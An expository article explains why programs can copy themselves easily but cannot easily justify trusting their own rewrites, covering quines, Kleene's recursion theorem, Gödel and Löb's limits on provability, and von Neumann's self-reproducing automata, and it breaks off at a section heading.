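# Why programs can easily copy themselves but cannot easily trust their own rewrites

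## Copying, rewriting and approving: the background

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions. Computability theory, which concerns what mechanical procedures can and cannot do, and the theory of formal proof both apply to such programs. Much of the interest in them concerns agents, which are programs that take in information and choose actions. An agent that could improve its own program might use the improved version to improve it again, and so on.

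That thought treats three acts as one. An agent can copy its program, produce a changed version (a rewrite), and approve the rewrite with good reason before control passes to its successor, the agent that runs afterwards. A new agent that the old one builds from scratch also counts as a successor, since the same questions arise. Copying and rewriting are mechanical, and very small programs can do both, but approving a rewrite with good reason is difficult.

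Suppose a one-line program takes an input x and returns x + x. Copying the program means producing the same line again, and anyone can check the copy by comparing the two texts symbol by symbol. Rewriting it means producing a different line. A search-and-replace command can change the plus sign to a multiplication sign, giving x × x, without doing any arithmetic. But to approve the change, somebody has to compare what the two lines do. They return the same numbers on inputs 0 and 2, but on input 3 the old line returns 6 and the new one returns 9. A tester who tried only 0 and 2 would have approved a program that no longer doubles its input.

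That case is easy because a reader can see what both lines do. A harder case adds a search before the original line. The program now tries all whole numbers a, b, c from 1 upwards and all n from 3 upwards, and does the doubling only after finding aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This edit takes a minute to type, but deciding whether the edited program ever returns anything means settling Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians some 350 years. No such numbers exist, so the program searches forever and never reaches the doubling.

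Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, make the same distinction formally. They model an agent and a proposed update as two programs, with a certifier between them. The certifier is a procedure, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, that must always halt with a yes or a no. The step in their proofs that produces a new program is "purely syntactic", meaning that it works on text and succeeds even if the resulting program would run forever. The update's worth, however, depends on behaviour that may never end and on the standard used to judge it. They allow the true measure of performance to be one that no program can compute. A more modest standard is safety, for instance that the successor never takes some forbidden action. Under either standard, the hardest case is a successor that reasons better than the program that wrote it, because that program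 cannot work out the successor's particular decisions in advance.

A second machine can check the first for errors, but then nothing checks the second, and a third would also go unchecked. The mathematician John von Neumann made this point in the discussion after his 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Redundancy still greatly reduces errors from malfunction, where a machine departs from its design at random. Suppose a machine errs once in 10¹⁰ operations and a problem takes 10¹² operations. One machine alone will make about a hundred errors, but three that compare results after every operation and follow the majority will fail about once in 33 million problems. Redundancy gives no protection against a bad design, since three faithful copies of the x × x program will all give 9 for twice 3.

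### From reproduction to improvement

Writers blurred the distinctions between copying, rewriting and approving before there were computers. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace the idea of machines that breed and evolve to the 1860s. By the 1930s, magazine fiction included machines that design their own offspring. In John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), a thinking machine is given the task of making better versions of itself.

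Since the 1940s, scientists have often treated self-copying and self-improvement as one subject. Von Neumann's lecture outlines an automaton that builds a copy of itself, and near its end he moves in half a sentence from automata that reproduce to automata that "construct higher entities". Elsewhere he separated the two ideas. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) quotes his separate question of whether construction can progress "from simpler types to increasingly complicated types". The history in *From Idea to Reality* shows that others were less careful. In a single 1957 speech, the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse went from a workshop that reproduces itself to artificial intelligence that would do mathematics better than people. In 1961 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov combined reproduction and progress towards "a higher degree of perfection" in one question.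 Edward Moore did separate them. In 1956 he proposed self-copying factories but advised against letting one evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

The confusion matters because results about copying are strong and easy to quote, and they make claims about improvement seem scientifically settled even though they don't support those claims. A machine can build something more complicated than itself without anyone having a reason to think the product is better. Evolution works without such reasons because other variants survive when bad ones die out, but an agent that overwrites its only program has no other variant left if the rewrite is bad.

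### Programs as text

A program is a finite string of symbols, so another program can take it as input or produce it as output. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives a simple way to write a Turing machine as such a string. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. The instruction "in state 0, on reading a 1, go to state 2, write a 0 and move right" becomes 0,1,10,0,01, with the states in binary and 01 as the code for "right". Joining the instructions with commas gives one string that describes the whole machine.

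Programs that write other programs can be just as simple. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025), a set of course notes, describes two, called Print and Pipe. Print takes a string such as "hello" and returns the text of a program that only outputs "hello". Pipe takes the texts of two programs and returns the text of a third, which runs the first program and feeds its result to the second. Neither Print nor Pipe has to run the programs it handles. A program can use tools like these to obtain its own text, as in quines (programs that print themselves) and Kleene's recursion theorem.

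Since strings can be coded as numbers, every program has a number, called its program index. The notation φ_e stands for the function that program number e computes. If program 57 doubles its input, then φ_57(4) = 8. Programs with different indices can compute the same function, as x + x and 2 × x do. Every function that has a program has infinitely many programs, because we can keep padding a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes this method. A rewrite can therefore change much of a program's text without changing its behaviour. Changing a single symbol can also alter nearly every answer, as when x + x becomes x × x.

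### Universal machines and endless runs

A universal machine is a single program that can run any other program. It takes an index e and an input x and returns φ_e(x). Turing proved in the 1930s that such machines exist, and von Neumann found this ability no more mysterious than the ability to read a dictionary and a grammar and follow their instructions. Universality removes the last mechanical obstacle for a self-modifying agent, because the same hardware can run the old program and any rewrite of it. The agent can install a successor by loading a different text.

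Some programs, though, run forever. Consider a program that starts from its input and keeps adding 2 until it reaches exactly 10. On input 4 it stops after three additions. On input 3 it jumps from 9 to 11 and never stops, so φ_e(3) is undefined, meaning it has no value. φ_e is therefore in general a partial function, one that may lack a value for some inputs.

A universal machine is of limited help in finding the bad inputs. If the program it runs halts, an observer will eventually see that, but otherwise the observer sees only that it has not halted yet. A finite proof can show that a program will never halt, which no finite amount of watching can do. Here the proof is easy, because odd numbers never reach 10.

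### Theories, consistency and soundness

Tests check only some inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. For example, ordinary arithmetic proves that x + x = 2 × x for every x, so an agent with that proof can safely replace one expression with the other without testing any inputs. To approve rewrites using proofs, however, the agent needs a fixed definition of what counts as a proof.

In logic, a theory is a formal system of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in it is a finite sequence of formulas, and a program can check whether each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all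 numbers have it. The set theory ZFC is far stronger and is enough for all ordinary mathematics.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Proofs in an inconsistent theory are worthless, because such a theory proves every statement, including "this rewrite is safe" for every rewrite. Soundness is a stronger property. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still be unsound. For example, a small theory about order could have the axioms that of any two different numbers, one comes before the other, and that there is a largest number. These axioms are true of the collection 0, 1, 2, so no contradiction follows from them, but the theory is false of the whole numbers because they have no largest member.

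### Proofs about proofs

An agent that plans to hand over to a successor which also acts on proofs must reason about proofs, and arithmetic can express such reasoning. Kurt Gödel's method, the same one that gave programs their indices, assigns a code number to each formula and each proof. A program can check whether x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y, so a formula of arithmetic can represent this relation. The provability predicate, written □φ, then means "there is a number that codes a proof of φ" in some named theory. For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is the statement that some number codes a proof of 1 + 1 = 2.

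It is easy to confuse □φ with φ. One is about the existence of a proof, the other about whatever φ is about. For a theory T such as PA, and with □ standing for provability in T, three links hold, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* credits in this form to Martin Löb:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.
- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.

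The list does not include the step from □φ back to φ. The soundness schema is the collection of all statements "if □φ, then φ", one for each formula φ. An agent would want this schema when reasoning that a successor's proofs will lead to true conclusions. In its simplest instance, φ is an absurdity such as 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, that instance amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which is how the consistency of T is written in arithmetic.

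Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out even this. A consistent theory T with mechanically recognisable axioms and at least the strength of PA does not prove its own consistency. A different theory may prove it, as ZFC does for PA, but ZFC cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem also depends on how one writes "provable" as a formula. J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial predicate that picks out the same provable formulas as the usual one whenever T is consistent, and with that predicate T does prove a sentence that looks like its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore restricts the theorem to predicates that meet conditions like those above. Rosser's predicate does not meet them, and an agent cannot use it to chain a successor's proofs together in the ordinary way.

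The theorem also yields a more troubling example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. The theory is PA with the added axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, because deriving a contradiction from the new axiom would amount to proving PA's consistency in PA. Yet the axiom is false. A program that searches all the proofs of PA and halts when it finds a proof of 0 = 1 will never halt, but the enlarged theory proves that it will. An agent that relied on this theory could approve a successor that waits for the search to finish before doing anything useful, and no contradiction would reveal the mistake.

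A consistent theory at least as strong as PA cannot prove that a program never halts if the program does halt. The theory could check the program's finite run step by step and prove that it halts, which would contradict the first proof. Consistency is therefore enough to trust a proof that a program will never do a certain thing, provided a finite run would expose a violation. Trusting a proof that a program will eventually do something requires more than consistency. But an agent reasoning inside such a theory cannot prove even that the theory is consistent, by Gödel's theorem. Löb's theorem extends this limit to every instance of the soundness schema whose φ the theory does not already prove.

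## How a program can print and use its own text

An agent needs the text of its program in order to rewrite it. On an ordinary computer it can usually read the text from a file, but this depends on someone having stored the file in a known place. A quine is a program that outputs exactly its own source text without taking any input, so it doesn't need the file. Douglas Hofstadter named these programs after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, and his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* made them widely known.

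A program cannot print its own text just by quoting all of it, because the program is always longer than the quotation. The Python program `print('hello')` is 14 characters long and prints 5. To print those 14 characters we can write `print("print('hello')")`, but that takes 23. However often we repeat this, the program is at least nine characters longer than its output. A program that quoted its own text in full would also have to quote that quotation, and so on without end, which is impossible in a finite string. Hadzilacos makes the same point about Print, a tool that turns any text into a program that outputs it. If we apply Print to a program M, we get a program that outputs M, but M is not the text of the program we got.

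The argument assumes that every piece of the output needs a stored copy of its own. A quine avoids this by storing one string and using it twice. The same thing works in English:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this sentence ends up writing the sentence itself. The words outside the quotation marks are instructions, and the words inside are the text they apply to. The quoted words supply both halves of the result, so no third copy is needed.

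### Two lines of Python

The following program is a quine:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a string under the name s. The string has 20 characters, excluding the outer quotation marks and counting `\n` as one character, a line break. In the second line, the percent sign between the two s's is Python's formatting operator. It treats the string on its left as a template and fills the gap in it with the value on its right. Here the template and the value are the same string.

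Two codes in the template need explaining. The code `%r` marks the gap. Python fills it with the value as a programmer would type it, which means adding quotation marks and turning the line break back into `\n`. The code `%%` stands for one ordinary percent sign, since a single percent sign would look like the start of a gap. Python copies everything else unchanged. Going through the template from left to right, we get this:

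| Characters in the string s | What Python prints for them | Where this belongs in the program |
|---|---|---|
| `s = ` | `s = ` | start of line 1 |
| `%r` | `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'` | rest of line 1 |
| a line break | a line break | between the lines |
| `print(s ` | `print(s ` | start of line 2 |
| `%%` | `%` | the operator in line 2 |
| ` s)` | ` s)` | end of line 2 |

The pieces add up to 40 characters, the length of the program, and match it throughout. The output can be as long as the program because `%r` takes up two characters in the template but expands to 23 in the output.

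Python builds the whole output from the string, so if we add a comment only to the second line, the program prints the original version without the comment. If we add the comment to the string instead, the program prints a new version with the comment in both the string and the second line, and this version is itself a quine.

The same trick works in a much simpler language than Python. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss uses a language with two symbols, 1 and #, and only five kinds of instruction. Its programs store strings in registers. The instruction 1# adds a 1 to the end of the first register, and 1## adds a #. A program called write turns any string into the instructions for writing it, so it turns 1# into 1#1##. Another program, diag, takes a string x and returns the instructions for writing x, followed by x itself, so it turns 1#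 into 1#1##1#. Running that result first puts x into the register and then runs x with x's own text as input.

Moss gets a quine by applying diag to its own text. The resulting program writes the text of diag into the register and then runs diag on it. Given its own text, diag returns the instructions for writing that text, followed by the text itself. Together these make up the program that is running. The language needs only a way to write strings and a way to join programs end to end, and has no templates or quotation marks.

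### Kleene's theorem in two forms

A quine does nothing with its text except print it. A self-modifying agent has to search the text, change it or pass it on. Kleene's recursion theorem, named after the American logician Stephen Kleene, covers every such use at once. In the form that Kleene gave it, the theorem concerns programs with two inputs:

> For every program p with two inputs, there is a program e such that φ_e(y) = φ_p(e, y) for every y.

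The equals sign means that both sides have the same value or that neither has one. The program p performs some task on a program text and a further input y. By the theorem, there is a program e that takes only y and performs the same task on its own text and y. Hadzilacos recommends reading this as permission to use an extra instruction, GetSelf, anywhere in a program. GetSelf returns the text of the program that contains it.

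One of Hadzilacos's examples starts from a program T that takes a program text m and a number x. If x is 0, T returns 1. Otherwise T runs m on x − 1 and multiplies the result by x. For x above 0, T returns 3x if m always returns 3, and x² if m adds 1 to its input. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program e that does what T does when m is e's own text. On input 4, e runs itself on 3 and multiplies the result by 4. The calls continue down to 0, where e returns 1, so the result is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The program e computes the factorial function, even though T does not refer to itself.

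The logician Hartley Rogers later gave the theorem a form that is closer to the subject of rewriting. Let f be a total computable function, which means that some program computes f and always halts with a value. Since programs are texts, we can read f as a rewriting rule that turns any program x into a program f(x). Rogers's form is then:

> For every total computable f, there is a program e such that φ_e = φ_f(e).

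Here φ_f(e) is the function that the rewritten program f(e) computes. The rule f may change all of the text of e, but e and f(e) still compute the same function. Mathematicians call such an e a fixed point of f.

### The proof

The proof uses one tool, the s-m-n theorem. It establishes that a mechanical procedure can take a program with several inputs, plus values for some of them, and return a program that has those values built in and takes only the remaining inputs. Given the value 3 for x and a program that multiplies x by y, the procedure returns a program that multiplies 3 by y, perhaps by adding the line x = 3 at the top. Like Print and Pipe, the procedure edits text without running it, so it always finishes.

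Now let f be any total computable rewriting rule. The proof builds e in three steps.

1. For each program x, let d(x) be the program that works as follows. On input y, it first runs x on x's own text, which is to say that it computes φ_x(x). If this returns a value, it treats the value as a program and runs that program on y. By the s-m-n theorem, d is a total computable function. If φ_x(x) has no value, d(x) still exists as a text, and running it simply never produces an answer.
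2. Combine d with the rule f. A program can take any x, write down d(x), and apply f to it. Let v be an index of this program, so that φ_v(x) = f(d(x)) for every x. Since d and f both always finish, v always halts.
3. Let e = d(v).

On an input y, the program e first computes φ_v(v), by the definition of d. By the definition of v, the result is f(d(v)), which is f(e) because d(v) is e. The program e then runs f(e) on y, so it returns whatever f(e) returns, and runs forever if f(e) does. Hence φ_e = φ_f(e), so e is a fixed point.

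The self-reference comes from step 3, where the construction gives v its own text. *What is the Recursion Theorem?* (2018) instead builds the rule f into d at the start, so that d(x) applies f to φ_x(x) and then runs the result, and v is an index of d alone. The fixed point is again d(v).

Each form of the theorem follows quickly from the other. To get Kleene's form from Rogers's, take a two-input program p and let f(x) be p with x built in as its first input. A fixed point e of f behaves like f(e), which is p with e built in as its first input. In the other direction, Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, takes a rule f and uses Kleene's form to write a program that obtains its own text, applies f to it, and runs the result. This program behaves like its own rewrite, as Rogers's form requires.

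The theorem implies that quines exist. Let f(x) be a program that ignores any input and prints x. The tool Print computes f and always finishes. By the theorem, some program e behaves like f(e), which prints e, so e prints its own text.

On a Turing machine, an exact copy takes slightly more care, because the machine may leave parts of its calculation on the tape beside the output. Moschovakis uses a procedure called tidy, which turns any machine into one that gives the same output and then wipes the rest of the tape. The recursion theorem supplies a machine z that outputs the text of tidy(z). Since tidy(z) has the same output as z, it prints its own text and leaves nothing else on the tape.

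### Where the theorem came from

Kleene published the theorem in 1938 in a short paper about notations for ordinals, which are numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. According to Moschovakis, the statement and complete proof take up the last two lines of a section and have no title. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* add that Kleene gave little explanation, and that logicians realised only later how many self-referential constructions the theorem could unify. Rogers's 1967 textbook helped to establish the present names. Many authors call it the "second recursion theorem" because another of Kleene's results is also called the recursion theorem.

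Kleene's original proof is even shorter than the one above. Let S(q, x) be the program q with x built in as its first input. Given a two-input program p, let q be the program that takes inputs t and y and runs p on S(t, t) and y. Then let e = S(q, q). Running e on y means running q on q and y, which means running p on S(q, q) and y. Since S(q, q) is e, this runs p on e and y.

This is almost the same as the Python quine. The program q is a template with a gap, and S(q, q) is the template with its own text in the gap, just as `s % s` is. The proof only has to run p, not arbitrary programs, so it doesn't need a universal machine. It therefore works even in some restricted languages where every program halts.

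Teachers have tried ever since to explain how anyone would think of this proof. Moschovakis reports that students once asked Kleene, who replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. Moschovakis suspects that similar results in the λ-calculus, a notation for functions invented by Kleene's teacher Alonzo Church, guided him. Kleene's recollections support this. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, dates the idea to some time before July 1935, when he proved it in the λ-calculus under the name "circular definition". When he needed it again for the 1938 paper, he remembered the earlier version and found a proof less than one line long.

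Kleene applied the theorem in 1951 to von Neumann's self-reproducing automata, which use a description of themselves in the same two ways that a quine uses its string. Logicians use a similar construction to write a sentence of arithmetic about its own provability, and the usual proof of Löb's theorem depends on such a sentence.

### What a program can do with its own text

Applying the theorem takes no ingenuity. Hadzilacos describes a single program, Recursify, that takes the text of any two-input program T and returns the text of the corresponding self-using program. A programmer can write T as if someone else were going to supply the program text, and Recursify turns it into a program that supplies that text itself. Fenner stresses that the theorem is not specific to Turing machines and holds for every general-purpose programming language, including C, Java, Python and Lisp.

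A program that uses its own text spends the first part of each run constructing it because, as Fenner points out, no program really starts with its own text in storage. The factorial program above repeats that construction every time it runs itself on a smaller number, which makes it a poor way to compute factorials. The extra computing time would matter much less for an agent that consults its text only occasionally.

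Once a program has its own text, it can process it like any other text. It can count the characters, compress them, or search them for a particular instruction. Fenner describes a program that compares its input with its own text, accepting if they match and rejecting otherwise. Two programs can also have each other's texts. Fenner credits Raymond Smullyan with the result that, for any two tasks, there are two programs that each perform one of the tasks and have the texts of both programs. An agent and its successor could each obtain the other's program in this way, although neither text is long enough to contain full copies of both.

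All of this works without any understanding of what the program is copying. The faulty doubling program from the previous section, x × x, fits into a quine without difficulty:

```
s = 's = %r\ndef double(x): return x * x\nprint(s %% s)'
def double(x): return x * x
print(s % s)
```

The middle line plays no part in the printing, but the program still reproduces it exactly, and so will every later copy. A correct function in the same place would be copied just as exactly.

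### Having the text without knowing what it does

Fenner argues that the theorem lets us make machines self-aware. He says this refutes critics of artificial intelligence who used to argue that machines could not act like humans because, unlike humans, they are not self-aware. The theorem makes machines self-aware only in a weak sense. A program that has its own text has complete information about itself, because the text determines everything the program will ever do, but the theorem does not help with extracting particular facts from the text.

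A program cannot learn its answer on an input by running itself on that same input and waiting for the result. In one of Fenner's exercises, a program R obtains its own text and runs it on whatever input R was given. Running R starts a second run of R, which starts a third, and no run ever returns anything. In another exercise, a program runs itself on the empty input and then gives the opposite of the answer it gets. This program also runs forever, so there is no contradiction, because it never gets an answer to reverse. A program can still usefully run its own text on smaller inputs, as the factorial program does.

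Even when self-reference produces a sensible program, we may not know whether the program halts. The textbook chapter *The Recursion Theorem* gives the Collatz function as an example. The usual rule is to halve a number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and stop on reaching 1. Starting from 6, the rule gives nine numbers: 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A program that counts them can return 1 if its input is 1, and otherwise apply the rule once, run its own text on the result, and add 1. The recursion theorem guarantees that this program exists, but it doesn't resolve the Collatz conjecture, which says that the program halts on every starting number. Kleene had already recognised in the 1930s version that the theorem guarantees a program for a given circular definition without determining which inputs give the program a value. He noted that there may be no such inputs.

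Knowledge of one's text also falls short when the aim is as simple as getting rid of waste. Suppose we want a rewriting rule that replaces every program by the shortest program with the same behaviour. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to prove that no computable rule can do this. Assume that such a rule exists, and let R be a program that works as follows:

1. R obtains its own text and notes its length.
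2. R applies the rule to one program after another until the result is a program M whose text is longer than R's.
3. R runs M on whatever input R received.

The search in step 2 must succeed. There are infinitely many computable functions but only finitely many texts of any given length, so some functions' shortest programs must be longer than R. Once R has found M, it behaves exactly as M does but is shorter, which contradicts the assumption that M was the shortest program with its behaviour. A further exercise in Fenner's notes extends the result to show that no computable rule can guarantee even a program whose length is at most the square of the shortest possible length.

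Despite these examples, a program can still discover some facts about itself. Many are easy to read off its text, and a proof can establish much harder ones. The recursion theorem gives the program its full text without requiring any ingenuity, but the program must still analyze that text to discover these facts.

### A fixed point for every rewriting rule

Rogers's form implies that every computable rewriting rule that always finishes leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. If improving a program means changing its answers for the better, no such rule improves every program.

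The corollary is obvious for some goals. If the goal is to answer ten questions correctly, a program that already answers all ten cannot be improved. The corollary is more informative when there is no best program. Suppose the goal is to return as large a number as possible on every input. Any program that returns a number is then worse than one that returns that number plus 1. Let f be the rule that makes any program add 1 to its result. This rule improves every program that always returns a number, yet by the theorem it has a fixed point e. Any number e returned would have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible, so e never returns one. In the proof's construction, e computes f(e) and runs it, f(e) runs e in order to add 1 to the result, and the process repeats forever.

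By the corollary, a computable rule will still miss some program even if it tries to treat such endless programs separately, for example by replacing each of them with a program that returns 1. Adding exceptions doesn't help either. The proof shows how to construct a fixed point from the text of the rule, so the rule's designer can find e and amend the rule to treat e specially. But the amended rule is also a computable rule that always finishes, so the same construction finds a fixed point for it. Even if the rule doesn't always finish, a program can try to apply the rule to its own text and run the result. Either the rule never produces a rewrite of this program, or it produces one that behaves the same way as the original.

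The corollary concerns only the answers that programs give. Two programs with the same answers can differ greatly in speed and length, so a rule could still make a fixed point faster without changing its answers. The corollary also guarantees only one unimproved program for each rule, and that program may be one that nobody would want to run, like the endless e above. An agent needs to improve only its own program, but it cannot justify a rewrite by claiming that the rule behind it works on every program. It needs some reason to believe that the rule works on the program it has.

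## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine and what it leaves out

A quine only outputs text, which something else has to run. John von Neumann wanted a machine that would build a second working machine out of loose parts. He was also interested in the larger question of whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. In lectures he gave in 1949, edited posthumously by Arthur Burks for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann observed that yes and no both seem like obvious answers. The answer seems to be no if you think of factories, where a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes because it has to contain a plan of the product as well as the means of carrying it out. But today's organisms descend from much simpler ones, which suggests that the answer is yes.

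To make the question precise, von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of parts of about a dozen kinds. Burks pieced together a list of eight kinds from the notes and memories of people who heard an earlier version in 1948. Four of them handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. Von Neumann warned against choosing parts as capable as living organisms, because that would assume the answer, and against starting from single atoms, because that would turn the problem into one of physics and chemistry.

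### Constructor, copier, controller and description

Von Neumann writes φ(X) for a description of a machine X. (This φ is unrelated to the functions φ_e.) The description is a chain of girders that encodes the steps for assembling X, with a side piece standing for 1 and a missing side piece for 0.

The constructor A follows any such description and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier B turns one description into two without interpreting it. The controller C only switches A and B on at the right times, joins things together and cuts them loose. To reproduce, the combined machine A+B+C needs its own description, φ(A+B+C). One cycle then goes like this:

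1. C starts B, which makes two copies of φ(A+B+C) from the one it receives.
2. C starts A, which uses up one copy in building a new A+B+C.
3. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the pair.

The new machine can repeat the cycle. The old one has lost its description, but Burks points out that it could keep one if B made three copies instead of two. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann has A build first and B copy afterwards, and the old machine keeps the original description.

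The design isn't circular, because A, B and C work for any X, and an engineer can finish all three before anyone writes φ(A+B+C). The description doesn't have to describe itself, because B copies it.

Von Neumann later moved the machine to an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. A machine that fills a 10 × 10 block has 100 cells. Its description takes at least 212, because it needs one number for each cell, six more for size and position, and a punctuation mark after every number. The machine therefore has no room for its own description, just as a program has no room for a full quotation of itself. But it doesn't have to contain the description, because a copier of fixed size can copy a description of any length. Von Neumann died before finishing the grid version, and Burks showed how to complete it.

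A machine might instead inspect itself and copy what it finds. Von Neumann rejected this because inspecting a working machine means sending signals into it, which may activate and change it. A description does not change while B reads it. He also suspected that self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes. That was probably too pessimistic, since *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of later work, treats self-examination as another way for a machine to reproduce.

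Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match von Neumann's parts with those of a Python quine. Applied to the two-line quine from the previous section, their comparison looks like this:

| Part of the machine | Its job | Counterpart in the quine |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor A | builds what the description specifies | `s % s`, which expands the template into a program |
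| Copier B | copies the description unread | `%r`, which inserts the string itself |
| Controller C | runs A and B and releases the result | `print` |
| φ(A+B+C) | describes the other three | the string s |

The quine has less to reproduce than von Neumann's machine. Python does the expanding and inserting for the quine, which never has to output a copy of Python. Von Neumann's machine has to build a new constructor and a new copier. In the grid version, it also sends the finished machine a signal to start it.

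*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) identifies von Neumann's basic requirement as using one description twice, once by following it and once by copying it. Living cells meet this requirement, and so do the self-copying programs in Tierra, a computer simulation of evolution.

### The critical size

Von Neumann concluded that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler machines, but a larger one can build machines as complicated as itself or more so, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was "in the millions" for parts like those in his design, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also had no definition of "complication", a concept he called "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". He used it to mean roughly how difficult a machine's tasks can be.

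Von Neumann's design refutes the claim that machines can build only simpler machines, since a machine that builds its equal is a counterexample. It is much weaker evidence for a critical size, because reproduction can be very simple if the parts are capable enough. Burks gave the example of a grid where any cell switches on when a neighbour is on, so a single "on" cell reproduces itself across the grid.

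McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* traces the attempts to exclude such cases. Burks proposed that a self-reproducing machine should also be a Turing machine. In 1973 Herman met that requirement with cells simpler than von Neumann's. They spread like a crystal, and each contains the working head of a universal Turing machine. In 1984 Langton proposed that the machine should separately copy and decode a description. His own small self-copying loop does this, but McMullin considers it trivial too. The ability to reproduce therefore doesn't mark any particular level of complication. Von Neumann had said that the critical number would depend on the choice of parts.

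The design can also produce offspring with a part that the parent lacks. Let D be any further machine, and give A+B+C the description φ(A+B+C+D). The offspring is A+B+C+D with the same description attached, so its own offspring will also have D. However, the plan for D was in the parent's description from the start. Von Neumann had noted in 1948 that when A builds something larger than itself, the instructions are presumably larger still. So the machine can carry out a more complicated plan than the one that produced it, but A, B and C don't supply such a plan.

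### Variation without judgement

Random changes can alter the plan. What they do depends on where they fall, and a quine that also carries a doubling function behaves in much the same way as von Neumann's machine:

```
s = 's = %r\ndef double(x): return x + x\nprint(s %% s)'
def double(x): return x + x
print(s % s)
```

The function `double` corresponds to D. Damage to the working A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing, just as misspelling `print` in the last line stops this program from printing anything. Damage to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the parent able to reproduce but makes the offspring sterile. Similarly, if we misspell `print` inside the string instead, the program still prints a successor, but that successor fails when run.

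A change to the description of D, by contrast, is inherited. If we replace the plus sign inside the string with `*`, the program still prints a successor, and the successor prints another, but every descendant contains `x * x` and squares its input. The original program still doubles its input, so testing its doubling function would not reveal the fault in the description.

Von Neumann expected most random changes to be lethal, but he made the capacity for inheritable changes part of what he meant by self-reproduction, partly to rule out growing crystals. B makes this inheritance possible by copying every description in the same way, regardless of its content. It therefore copies faults and improvements alike, and the more faithfully it copies, the longer both will last.

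Nothing in A, B, C or D determines whether a changed module is better than the old one. In nature, selection does this, as variants that leave more offspring become more common. The result depends on the environment as well as on the machine. Von Neumann argued that we can assign a value to any automaton only in combination with its environment. For example, a human body works well on land but not at the bottom of the ocean.

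Von Neumann left open whether machines that build machines can progress from less efficient to more efficient types. This was part of the last of the five questions he set himself, and he said a useful answer would need a clearer meaning of "efficiency". He noticed that machines reproducing on the same grid would eventually collide, and thought such conflicts might lead to natural selection under conditions that "deserve study". *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* notes that von Neumann's own example has no source of variation, so it doesn't evolve. McMullin likewise treats self-reproduction as necessary but not sufficient for Darwinian selection.

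Even with variation and competition, selection may not favour what a designer wants. A machine that lost its doubling module would have less to build and a shorter description to copy, so it might spread faster than machines that still double numbers. A designer who cared about doubling would have to test the machines and discard those that failed. The judgement would then come from the designer, who would miss any fault the tests did not detect.

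Von Neumann briefly considered a machine that changes its own description in response to what has happened to it. He saw no difficulty in adding the necessary devices and called this "a step in the right direction", though one that needed much more analysis. Such a machine would need some way of choosing the changes.

### A program that simulates and rewrites itself

Zhang and colleagues try to supply one. They argue that a program that improves itself needs more than a description of its structure, and that it must be able to simulate its own behaviour. Their construction uses three programs:

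- The simulator f_T takes a program x, runs it for at most T steps and records what happens.
- The evaluator V turns that record into a verdict, such as a score or a yes or no.
- The modifier M takes the verdict and the text of x and returns a new program text.

The three programs together form a rewriting rule, g(x) = M(V(f_T(x))). Each stage also passes along the text of x so that M can edit it. If all three programs always halt, g is a total computable function, so Kleene's recursion theorem applies.

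Zhang and colleagues state the result as a fixed point, a program ω with φ_ω = φ_g(ω). Read literally, this means only that the rewritten program g(ω) gives the same answers as ω. Their appendix is more precise and defines the program they need as one that outputs the text of its own successor. Kleene's form of the theorem provides such a program. Let p be the two-input program that takes a text e and an input y, ignores y, and returns g(e). Then some program ω satisfies φ_ω(y) = g(ω) for every y. Running ω produces a successor, running the successor produces another, and so on for as long as each new program keeps the same design.

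The limit T keeps ω from running itself forever, but it also restricts what ω can record about its own run. Recording T steps takes at least T steps of that run, so the record can cover earlier work but always stops before ω produces its verdict and rewrites itself. M and V can also call the simulator on a proposed successor to test it before accepting it.

### What they prove and what they conjecture

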